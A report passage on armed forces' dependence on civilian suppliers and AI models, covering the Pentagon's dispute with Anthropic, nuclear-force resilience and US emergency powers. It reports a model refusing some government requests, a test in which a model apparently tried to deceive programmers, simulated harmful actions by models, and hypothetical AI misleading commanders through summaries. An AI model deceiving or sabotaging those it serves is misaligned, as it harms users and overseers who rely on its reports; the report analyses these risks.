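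Microsoft took longer to decide. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and on 25 September announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It kept supplying cybersecurity services to Israel.

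According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data out within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said the withdrawal had not harmed the army's capabilities. The claim is hard to check but plausible, because the unit, unlike the drone crews off Crimea, had seven weeks' warning and another supplier to go to.

### Data, queues and slower service

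There is much less public evidence of suppliers altering military data. Gupta describes how Planet Labs, an American company that sells satellite images, agreed to a White House request in 2026 to withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone indefinitely, though it would release some case by case. Its customers lost access to images but were not given false ones, and an army that knew images were missing could look for them elsewhere.

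Governments and companies sometimes change the order in which they supply customers. Switzerland's defence ministry announced in July 2025 that its American Patriot air defence systems would arrive late because the United States was giving priority to countries supporting Ukraine. Gupta argues that politics also influenced which countries received Nvidia's newest AI chips first in late 2025. The Swiss knew about their delay because the Americans told them, but a change inside a supplier's scheduling software might not be announced.

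Gupta worries more about a "soft kill switch", where a supplier could slow an AI service down, make its answers a little less accurate or quietly substitute an older model, and then deny having done anything. She gives no example of this happening to an armed force. Such interference would be easiest against a force that reached the model over the internet. A supplier could not slow down a copy running on a military's own isolated computers, although it might supply a worse copy in the first place.

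Her comparison with fighter aircraft shows that this kind of dependence is older than AI. France kept the source code for important systems on the Rafale jets it sold to India, so India needs French permission to make substantial changes, including adding its own weapons.

### Commercial AI inside the Pentagon

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI. More than a million people had used the site by February 2026. Much of what they use it for is routine, such as summarising documents and drafting text, but a model that regularly left the same kind of warning out of its summaries could influence many of the decisions staff base on them.

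The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Since March 2025 it has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The fullest public account of this arrangement is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

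Anthropic supplies the Claude Gov model, and the Pentagon or a contractor installs it. The court found that Anthropic cannot then see what users ask, change the installed model or switch it off. The model also cannot change by itself, because its training has ended. Any change requires Anthropic to train a new version, which cloud companies and the Pentagon then test before anyone uses it in operations.

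The contract allowed the military to use Claude for analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two prohibitions. If an officer had ignored them, the company would probably not have known.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

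The limits became a problem in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI would make possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

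Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, feared that such limits would give a company power over operations. He said Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the Pentagon could phone them to request an exception. A commander would hardly have time for that during a battle. Rita Lin, the California judge, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits.

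Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to Claude's use in that situation. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did anything to interrupt the operation.

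On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it did not, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label, which he formally imposed in early March.

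The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that it could not easily stop using the model immediately. Gupta reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX to bring advanced AI onto its classified networks.

### Why two courts disagreed

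Two courts heard the case because Hegseth had used two laws, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. One is a procurement law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and Congress requires challenges to its use to be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused the procurement law. She held that the law covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

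The government's explanation also changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Judge Lin found this hard to believe, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to an agreement.

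The Washington appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that under the 2018 law, a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive if it can manipulate a product in a way that stops the customer from using it. The majority accepted that Anthropic could not access an installed model, but reasoned that Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

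The majority had some evidence that built-in restrictions could interfere with government use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that, according to the opinion, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin's order describes such a case in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals like these are inconvenient, but users can see them.

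On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the judges' reasoning, which relied on the timeline. Anthropic campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 while the Pentagon expanded its business with the company, and the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks collapsed.

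Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law also required deception or intent to subvert, and did not cover a company honestly enforcing limits the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### Who has the better argument?

The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable point about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a company can decline military business, but should not become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Starlink's absence off Crimea shows that a private decision can stop an attack, though the circumstances were very different.

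However, the two limits Anthropic wanted were in a contract that the Pentagon could read before signing. A general who knows a tool is unavailable for a task can plan to use another one. The Ukrainian drone crews could not plan around a limit they apparently discovered at sea. The Pentagon could also have ended Anthropic's contract in the usual way, as Judge Lin pointed out. The government replied that ending the contract would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products.

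The public record supports Anthropic's position that it could not have switched off an installed Claude model during a battle. It also supports the Pentagon's concern that Anthropic could change how the next version behaved, and that testing might miss the change. The same is true of OpenAI, Google and every other company that trains a model for the armed forces. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Replacing Claude with another such model would remove a supplier that officials distrust, but leave the Pentagon just as dependent on whoever trains the next version.

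The appeals ruling also concerns what people might do to a model. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as reading the 2018 law to cover manipulation by "any person". The law may not apply if a model learned a harmful behaviour in training that nobody at the company intended.

Both rulings were still in force in autumn 2026. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) notes that the appeals decision did not overturn Judge Lin's. The label under the 2018 law therefore still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' military work, while the other label has no effect. Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that the government had already appealed an earlier temporary order from the Californian court.

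On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), is that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

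### How one fault could reach civilian and military users

Training an advanced model is so expensive that a developer will usually adapt the same one for many customers. A port might use it to plan loading, and an army might use it to plan what to send to the port. The two copies may run on separate networks and never communicate, but both will contain anything the model learned before the developer copied it.

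Suppose the model sometimes confuses two similar container codes and mistakes ammunition for engine parts. The port then puts the ammunition in the wrong stack, and the army's copy of the model, reading the same codes, reports that the right cargo has arrived. The army's records, which would normally expose the port's error, would instead appear to confirm it. Separating the networks would not help, because the two copies can make the same error without any connection between them.

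Testing may not find a rare fault. If a model makes a mistake once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The Pentagon would need to test about 30,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake once, and the testers would have to recognise that the answer was wrong. If a million users each made one request a day, the mistake would occur about 100 times a day.

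As with cloud software, civilian customers may find many faults before the armed forces do, but they would probably miss one that appeared only when someone asked about missiles. Even after the developer had corrected a fault for civilian customers, the military copy would keep it until a new version had passed its tests. A new version may not eliminate harmful behavior. In Anthropic's simulations of Mythos 5's attack, two later models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but still took some.

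Buying models from seven companies gives the Pentagon some protection if staff compare the models' answers, but separately trained models might still share an error learned from the same public documents.

### What people have done and AI has not

Of the four kinds of redirection, the evidence is by far the strongest for choosing who gets service. Musk did it by area, SpaceX by terminal and Microsoft by customer. The United States changed the order of a delivery queue when it delayed Switzerland's Patriots. Anthropic's staff influenced Claude's behavior by training it to refuse some requests, though the known refusals blocked tasks rather than secretly changing them. None of these cases involved a supplier feeding false data to the force it served.

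An AI system could do the same things only if somebody gave it access or it broke in. It would need to edit SpaceX's approved list to cut off a brigade's Starlink terminals, or control a depot's orders to misdirect spare engines. *Signals in the Noise* describes a similar hypothetical supply system. There is no public evidence that an AI system has used either kind of access against an armed force.

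AI would need less access if it misled commanders through the summaries and plans that officers already ask it to write, because it would not have to break into anything or give an order. The nearest real example is Mythos 5's attempt to deceive volunteer programmers during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but in that case someone warned that its code was harmful. An officer reading a summary on GenAI.mil might have nobody else to warn them, and would have to open the original documents to find out what the model had left out.

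## Which forces can fight without civilian infrastructure?

A ballistic missile submarine can stay at sea for months without civilian help, and a missile field can probably last for weeks. An army brigade can fight for a few days before it needs more fuel. All of them eventually need civilian industry, but the best prepared could outlast most blackouts.

Cold War planners expected a nuclear war to destroy power stations, telephone exchanges and factories, so they designed nuclear forces to strike back without them. An AI system that only switched off the grid would leave those forces in much easier conditions than they were designed for. This is the best objection to the claim that losing control of civilian AI could disarm a country. However, striking back might take only hours, whereas deterrence requires the same forces to stay ready every day for years.

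### How forces are made independent

Engineers and commanders usually combine several methods:

- They give a site its own generators, fuel and batteries.
- They shield electronics against electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion.
- They build separate networks of cables, radios and satellites, so that orders don't travel over the public internet.
- They keep old or simple equipment. The E-4B, an aircraft that serves as an emergency command post for the president, still has analogue flight instruments, which a pulse is less likely to damage.
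- They make weapons and command posts mobile, because an enemy has trouble hitting what it cannot find.
- They delegate authority in advance, so that commanders who lose contact know what to do. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

Delegated authority costs the least of these methods and is the hardest to test. It lets commanders act without a working communications link, but a commander might mistake a software failure for an attack and act on old orders. The United States says publicly that only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. Any current arrangement for officers to use them without the president's decision would be secret.

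### Shielding against electromagnetic pulse

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a powerful pulse of radio energy. The pulse can reach everything within sight of the explosion, an area that may be as large as a continent. Its fastest phase, called E1, can damage equipment directly or through the currents it creates in cables, according to the Whole Building Design Guide, an engineering reference. A slower phase drives currents through long power lines and can damage the grid's transformers.

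The Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998) sets out what a fixed site needs if it has urgent command work to do during and after such an attack:

1. A continuous metal enclosure, normally steel or copper, surrounds the equipment and has no gaps at the seams.
2. The enclosure has as few openings as possible. Every wire that enters needs a device to block the surge, such as a filter.
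3. People enter through a vestibule with two shielded doors or through a long metal corridor that weakens the pulse. The corridor must be at least five times as long as the diagonal of its opening, so one 2.1 metres high and 0.9 metres wide would have to be about 11.4 metres long.
4. The site has its own protected power supply and can do its wartime work without commercial electricity.
5. Engineers test the shield when they finish it and throughout its life, because a leak may cause no trouble in ordinary use.

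The 1998 edition applies the same requirements to every site in a command network, because one failed site could break the chain. A newer edition, GlobalSpec's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021), is in force.

A site that meets the standard is well protected against an AI failure on the grid, since it can run on its own power until its fuel runs out. It has no special protection against faulty software, because its filters stop surges but let ordinary data through, including bad updates.

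### Missile fields

Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, command posts and communications that warns of an attack and carries the president's orders to nuclear forces. Gebara (2026) told Congress in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that the American network has more than 150 systems, and that the Department of the Air Force manages about three-quarters of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates of 250. The figures probably differ because people disagree about what counts as a separate system.

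American missile fields have long used civilian electricity in normal times. Minnkota, a power cooperative, and its local members supplied 144 missile facilities in North Dakota (Fladhammer, 2026, *Powering the front line of the Cold War*). By 1968, defence sites were buying about a quarter of Minnkota's electricity. Rob Branting, who runs a museum at a former launch control site there, said that such sites had enough diesel for up to six weeks, three times the 14 days that the Pentagon plans for at its bases. But his site closed in the 1990s, and the Air Force may not keep as much fuel at active ones.

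A launch control site has three sources of power, according to *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2016). If the commercial supply fails, an automatic switch disconnects it and starts a diesel generator. If the generator fails too, batteries weighing about 1.8 tonnes each take over immediately. The Air Force keeps their running time secret, but the batteries should last long enough for the crew to launch its missiles.

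The silos, which are separate from the control sites, also have generators, according to *Power production provides generator support to two AFGSC missile fields* (Tryon, 2011). They have their own batteries too, and Minot Daily News (2026) showed technicians lowering a replacement battery into a silo by crane.

Branting's six-week figure would apply to a blackout but not to an attack. If a blast shuts the control site's air valves, the generator has to stop because it would use up the oxygen underground, and the crew would then depend on the batteries. A civilian AI failure would cause no blast, so the generator could keep running.

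A site with weeks of fuel could still lose its generator much sooner, because the generator draws on a 100-gallon tank that a pump refills from a larger one underground. The walk-through describes leaking pumps and an unreliable switch for starting them, though staff checked the tank every day and could refill it by hand. They needed technicians and parts from the support base for harder repairs, and the base might be short of both in a regional blackout.

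### Submarines and low-frequency radio

A nuclear-powered submarine makes its own electricity, fresh water and oxygen. In April 2026 a British missile submarine returned after 205 days at sea, according to Navy Leaders' *PM, First Sea Lord, and Defence Secretary Welcome Returning Royal Navy SSBN* (2026). Forces News' *Record-breakers* calls this the longest unbroken patrol. It was one day longer than a patrol that had ended the year before.

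Food is the obvious limit on how long a nuclear submarine can stay on patrol. Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) cites media reports that the submarines' designers allowed for three to four months of food. The crews on the record patrols must have packed extra, rationed what they had or taken more on board at sea.

A long patrol can also be a sign that a navy depends heavily on its shipyards. Britain has four missile submarines and always keeps at least one at sea. UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain's record-breaking submarine patrols* attributes the longer patrols to late maintenance, because the working submarines have to cover for any still in dock. If a software failure closed the shipyard for a month, the submarine on patrol could carry on, but its replacement might not be ready.

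Submarines also need to receive orders. Seawater blocks most radio signals, but very low frequencies reach a short way below the surface, so a submarine at shallow depth can receive slow, one-way messages. If the transmitters on shore stop working, the US Navy's E-6B aircraft can relay orders instead. Bombers use low-frequency radio too, and Air & Space Forces Magazine lists a receiver for it among the Air Force's nuclear command systems. These radios don't need the internet or a telephone company, but the stations on shore need a great deal of electricity.

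### Airborne command posts and protected satellites

The E-4B can fly for 12 hours without refuelling, according to the U.S. Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center* gives its endurance as 72 hours with refuelling in the air, which would take at least five refuellings. The tankers need an airfield with fuel, so the E-4B still depends on fuel suppliers even though it does not depend on any one base.

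The E-4B also needs contractors between flights. Bennet (2026) reports in *Joint Venture to Continue Modernization of USAF E-4B* that three small businesses have formed a joint venture to support the aircraft's communications until June 2037, for up to $984 million. Sierra Nevada Corporation is building the Air Force's replacement, the E-4C, from large civilian airliners.

Protected satellites depend less on ground facilities than most satellites do. Ayre's *The Legacy of Milstar 1* explains that Milstar satellites, first launched in 1994, could pass messages to one another without a ground relay station. The armed forces moved to a newer system, AEHF, in 2025. If crews lose their usual control centre, they can control AEHF satellites from mobile units, as they did in a test that MilitarySpot describes.

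*FY15 Air Force Programs*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), concluded that the AEHF satellite system could survive jamming and cyberattacks from outside. This is good evidence that a hacker could not easily break in, but it does not cover mistakes in the manufacturer's own software. The testers also found that repairs to the ground control equipment took too long in almost all areas, though this had not made the system less dependable. There is no public figure for how long the satellites could work without ground crews.

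### Troops and ships far from home

An army in the field brings its own generators and stocks, so a blackout at home may barely affect it at first. American planners generally expect a brigade to carry about three days of supplies. They expect a Marine expeditionary unit, a force of roughly 2,200 people that travels by ship, to carry about 15 days' worth. Hard fighting would use up fuel and ammunition faster than these figures assume.

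Warships can stay at sea much longer if a tanker refuels them. During a British carrier group's 2025 deployment, the tanker *Tidespring* spent 291 days away from home and supplied the group mainly with fuel, but also with food and water, according to the Royal Navy's *Spring comes to Plymouth as RFA tanker completes 291-day mission* (2026). But a tanker also has to refill, and if the pumps at its next port have no power, the warships will run short once it has delivered the fuel it has left.

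Deployed units may run out of up-to-date information before they run out of fuel. Before the 2026 war with Iran, the US Army moved network services for its Middle East headquarters to another part of the world for the first time. *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the aim was to let people in the crisis concentrate on it. The move gave the Army an alternative if its computers in the Middle East came under attack, but it made units there depend on equipment thousands of kilometres away.

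Commercial technology is becoming part of this equipment. *5 Major Developments in the Army's Next Generation Command and Control* (Host, 2026) reports that the Army is building its next command system on it. Corrado argues in an Air Force journal that the American military's growing use of commercial satellites may expose it to unacceptable risks. But losing a satellite link does not necessarily stop the fighting, as the Starlink outage of July 2025 showed in Ukraine.

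### What would run out first

Few public figures exist for how long these forces could last, and most measure something narrower than the ability to keep fighting. A submarine's longest patrol, for example, shows how long its crew and machinery held out in peacetime. The table assumes a long civilian outage without an enemy attack. Asterisks mark estimates.

| Function | Buffer | First civilian input to run out |
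|---|---|---|
| Missile launch control site | Up to six weeks of diesel at a former site; battery time secret | Repair parts or diesel* |
| Missile submarine on patrol | Food for three to four months by design; longest British patrol 205 days | Food* |
| E-4B command aircraft | 12 hours, or 72 with refuelling | Jet fuel for the tankers* |
| Protected satellites | No public figure | Parts and specialists for ground control* |
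| Army brigade | About three days* | Fuel* |
| Marine expeditionary unit | About 15 days* | Fuel* |
| Any unit that needs a current picture of the enemy | About an hour* | Data* |

Staff don't appear in the table because nobody has published how long they would keep coming to work. A submarine's crew is already on board, but launch crews, cooks and guards at a launch site need others to relieve them. In a North Dakota winter, the site's six weeks of diesel would not heat the homes of staff who live off base. Commanders could bring staff members' families onto the base if it had enough power and water for them.

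### Does modernisation bring in more civilian software?

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command network. The Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. Specialists disagree about whether the new equipment will make the network more robust or more vulnerable to software failures.

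Supporters of modernisation point out that old equipment has its own reliability problems. The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970, and Gebara told Congress that the Air Force was running extensive programmes to deal with obsolete parts. A missile with simple electronics is hard to hack, but it may need a component that no company makes any more.

New designs can also be harder to destroy. *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. An enemy with 20 missiles could not shoot down enough to disable the system. But if all 400 satellites ran the same software, one bad update might disable it.

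The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) notes that the Pentagon's communications, including those for nuclear forces, use services from many companies around the world, which gives attackers more ways in. A study described by Breaking Defense (2024) supports modernisation but warns that mixing commercial, foreign and government satellites makes it harder to put anyone in charge of the whole system.

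Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* goes further and calls for the armed forces to retire stand-alone equipment more slowly and keep training people to work without computers. It argues that corrupted software can spread through a whole network, whereas a human traitor usually does local damage. That is a good reason to keep a few simple backups, but old parts are still scarce.

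Maintenance data for the Minuteman missile force sit in about 60 disconnected systems, including local hard drives. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force is looking for an AI agent that can combine the data. The agent would have no part in launching missiles and would at first handle only unclassified information. It might help technicians find the right drawing much faster. But the separation between the 60 systems now limits how far an error can spread, and if technicians came to rely on one agent, they could repeat its mistake at many silos. Strict written procedures would catch some mistakes, but not those in the procedures themselves.

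Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reports that software is delaying Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman missiles, so the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman missiles longer than it planned. The Sentinel program also involves replacing more than 600 facilities in five states.

Outsiders can't say how much commercial software is in the systems that carry a launch order, because too much is secret. The National Institute for Public Policy acknowledges that specialists disagree about the size of the cyber threat. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) describes an audit, begun in January 2026, of cybersecurity in high-risk nuclear command systems. The audit's findings would be better evidence than either side has offered in public.

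On present evidence, modernisation probably replaces the danger of parts shortages with the danger of software faults. A parts shortage takes missiles out of service one at a time, so officials have months to respond, but a software fault could affect many systems on the same day. The Air Force could reduce both dangers by modernising while keeping one older system for sending orders, with no software in common with the new network.

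### Would a surviving nuclear force make a crisis safer?

Suppose an AI failure shut down ports, commercial clouds and much of the grid in the United States, while its nuclear forces kept working. For several weeks the country would be unable to send an armoured brigade overseas, but it could still destroy any state that attacked it.

In one view, weapons that survive a collapse of civilian infrastructure would be a safeguard, because they would give an enemy tempted to exploit the chaos a strong reason not to attack the United States itself. Submarines are especially useful because an enemy cannot easily find them. A president who knows they will survive can wait for better information before deciding what to do.

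The opposing view is that the president would have too few choices. If China moved against Taiwan during the outage, the United States might be unable to send enough conventional forces, and threatening nuclear war over a limited attack might not be believable. A nuclear threat would also do nothing about the cause of the outage, since it cannot deter a faulty AI system or restore power.

A failure could also look like the start of an attack. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials would regard an attack on nuclear command systems as highly escalatory. AEHF satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces, so a fault that cut off conventional forces might look like an attempt to cut off the president. As in RAND's Los Angeles exercise, officials might have to choose a response before they knew whether a state or an AI system was responsible.

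False alarms would be harder to dismiss too. The American warning system compares two kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites, before judging whether an attack is under way. If each gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. If a power or software failure disabled the radars, the satellites would still give a false alarm about once every 1,000 days, and officers would have no radar data to check it against.

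Other countries' forces matter as much as American ones. Gebara told Congress that China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads arrive, which would leave its leaders only minutes to decide whether to launch. If the same AI failure had disrupted their communications, they might be unable to ask Washington what was happening before they decided.

Which view is right therefore depends on what survives. Hidden submarines make it safer to wait, but weapons that outlast the warning sensors and the links between leaders could make a crisis more dangerous. The public record contains no case of a country losing most of its conventional forces to a civilian failure while its nuclear forces stayed ready, so there is no real crisis to test this against. Backup power and simple, separate communications for warning radars and national leaders would probably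 do more to prevent a nuclear war after such a failure than extra diesel at the silos.

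## Can governments take over civilian infrastructure in a crisis?

The US government can require a power station to run, make a factory fill military orders first, and requisition a merchant ship. It has much less authority to take over a company and run it in peacetime. Government orders help most when a company could do the work but does not want to or has promised its capacity to someone else, and less when the company has lost control of its own equipment.

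President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The next year Congress let the government's general wartime power to requisition property expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Some narrower powers remain. In a war, the president can take control of transport systems to move troops and equipment, as Woodrow Wilson did with the railways in 1917. The president can also take possession of a factory whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces.

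In an infrastructure emergency, officials would be more likely to use one of five other powers.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it allows | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | A need to promote national defence | President, or a cabinet secretary acting for the president | Make a company accept an order and fill it first | The customer, at the normal price |
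| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War, or an electricity emergency | Energy secretary | Make companies generate, deliver or exchange power | Usually electricity customers |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | A malicious electronic act, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that threatens the grid | President declares the emergency; energy secretary gives the orders | Any emergency measure needed to protect or restore the grid | Electricity customers, or defence sites for measures taken on their behalf |
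| Communications Act, section 706 | A national emergency for radio; war or the threat of it for wired networks | President | Close a network or put it under government control | Government |
| Ship requisition | A presidential proclamation | Transportation secretary | Buy or charter American-owned ships without the owner's consent | Government |

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

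Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Its definition of national defence now includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so officials could use it to get transformers to a blacked-out utility ahead of other customers. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined, and its managers can go to prison for up to a year.

Such an order can work well when suppliers are able to deliver but unwilling. In January 2001, gas suppliers wanted to stop selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility that was running out of money, because they doubted it would pay. They had plenty of gas and working pipelines, so the Clinton administration, and then the Bush administration, could use the act to keep the gas flowing for a few weeks.

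Much of the recent use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) has involved money instead of compulsion. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how the Trump administration used a separate part of the law covering loans, purchases and subsidies for minerals in 2025 and for energy projects in April 2026. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reports that President Trump invoked the act in June to rebuild weapons stocks that the war with Iran had run down.

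The power to give priority orders has a long history, but it also depends on Congress renewing it. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and government agencies could no longer put new defence orders ahead of a contractor's other work, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress restored it in November and has since extended it for a few months at a time. The latest extension, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), became law in early September as part of a stopgap budget and expires on 11 December 2026.

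A few parts of the act never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes. They include the legal basis for the voluntary sealift agreement, so shipping companies' promises to carry military cargo would remain in force if the rest of the act lapsed again.

A House bill would extend the rest of the act until 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. This limit would probably not delay the response to an AI failure by much, because a president can declare a national emergency within hours.

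### Emergency orders to the grid

Section 202(c) is the authority officials have used most in 2025 and 2026. It covers emergencies arising from a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". An AI failure that left people short of electricity would qualify, and no one would have to prove what had gone wrong.

The Department of Energy can issue the orders within a day of a request. The Texas grid operator applied for one on 24 January 2026 and the department issued it the same day, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists another for the Guam Power Authority, which supplies the island's military bases. The utility applied on 4 August, and the next day the department ordered it to run specified generating units for about three months.

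In May, for example, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) allowed the grid operator PJM to make data centres switch to their own generators before it cut off households. PJM had asked for this permission a day earlier because it expected a heatwave to leave it with less than 5,800 megawatts of spare capacity. The order lasted three days and let PJM decide which generators to use and when.

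That order exempted generators at defence sites, hospitals and water treatment plants, so it would not have used up a base's diesel. It did not mention commercial data centres that run military programs, though their owners might have argued that the centres served a "critical" need, which the order also exempted. Without an exemption, a data centre could have burned fuel in the heatwave that its military customers would need if a blackout came the following week.

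The department has also issued orders that no grid operator requested. Since May 2025 it has repeatedly told owners not to retire old power stations, most of them coal-fired. It had never done this before in its nearly 50-year history, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. By early April 2026 it had issued 43 section 202(c) orders and extensions of all kinds in less than a year, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026).

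In September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, limited the use of section 202(c) in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The case concerned the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which state regulators had agreed to let close. The court held that section 202(c) is a short-term last resort for shortages that threaten substantial harm and require immediate action by the department rather than the states. The department nevertheless issued a seventh order for the plant in November (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

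Section 215A allows much more than section 202(c). It lets the energy secretary order any emergency measure needed to protect the grid, without notice or a hearing, for 15 days at a time. Congress created this authority in 2015, along with the category of defense critical electric infrastructure. There is no public record of anyone using the authority.

The conditions for invoking this law could be a serious obstacle in an AI emergency. Unless the emergency involves a physical attack or a natural or nuclear disturbance, the law requires a "malicious act" using electronic communication. A hacker's intrusion would qualify, but a dispatch program that pursued the wrong goal might not, because no person would have acted maliciously and no court has decided whether an AI system can commit a malicious act by itself.

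### Communications networks and merchant ships

Under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the US president can close radio stations or let a government department run them in any national emergency. The president can do the same with wired networks only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. After Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt gave a federal board the power to close or take over radio stations, and amateur operators had to stop transmitting. No president has used the section to shut down the internet, and it is unclear whether a cloud data centre would count as a facility for wire communication.

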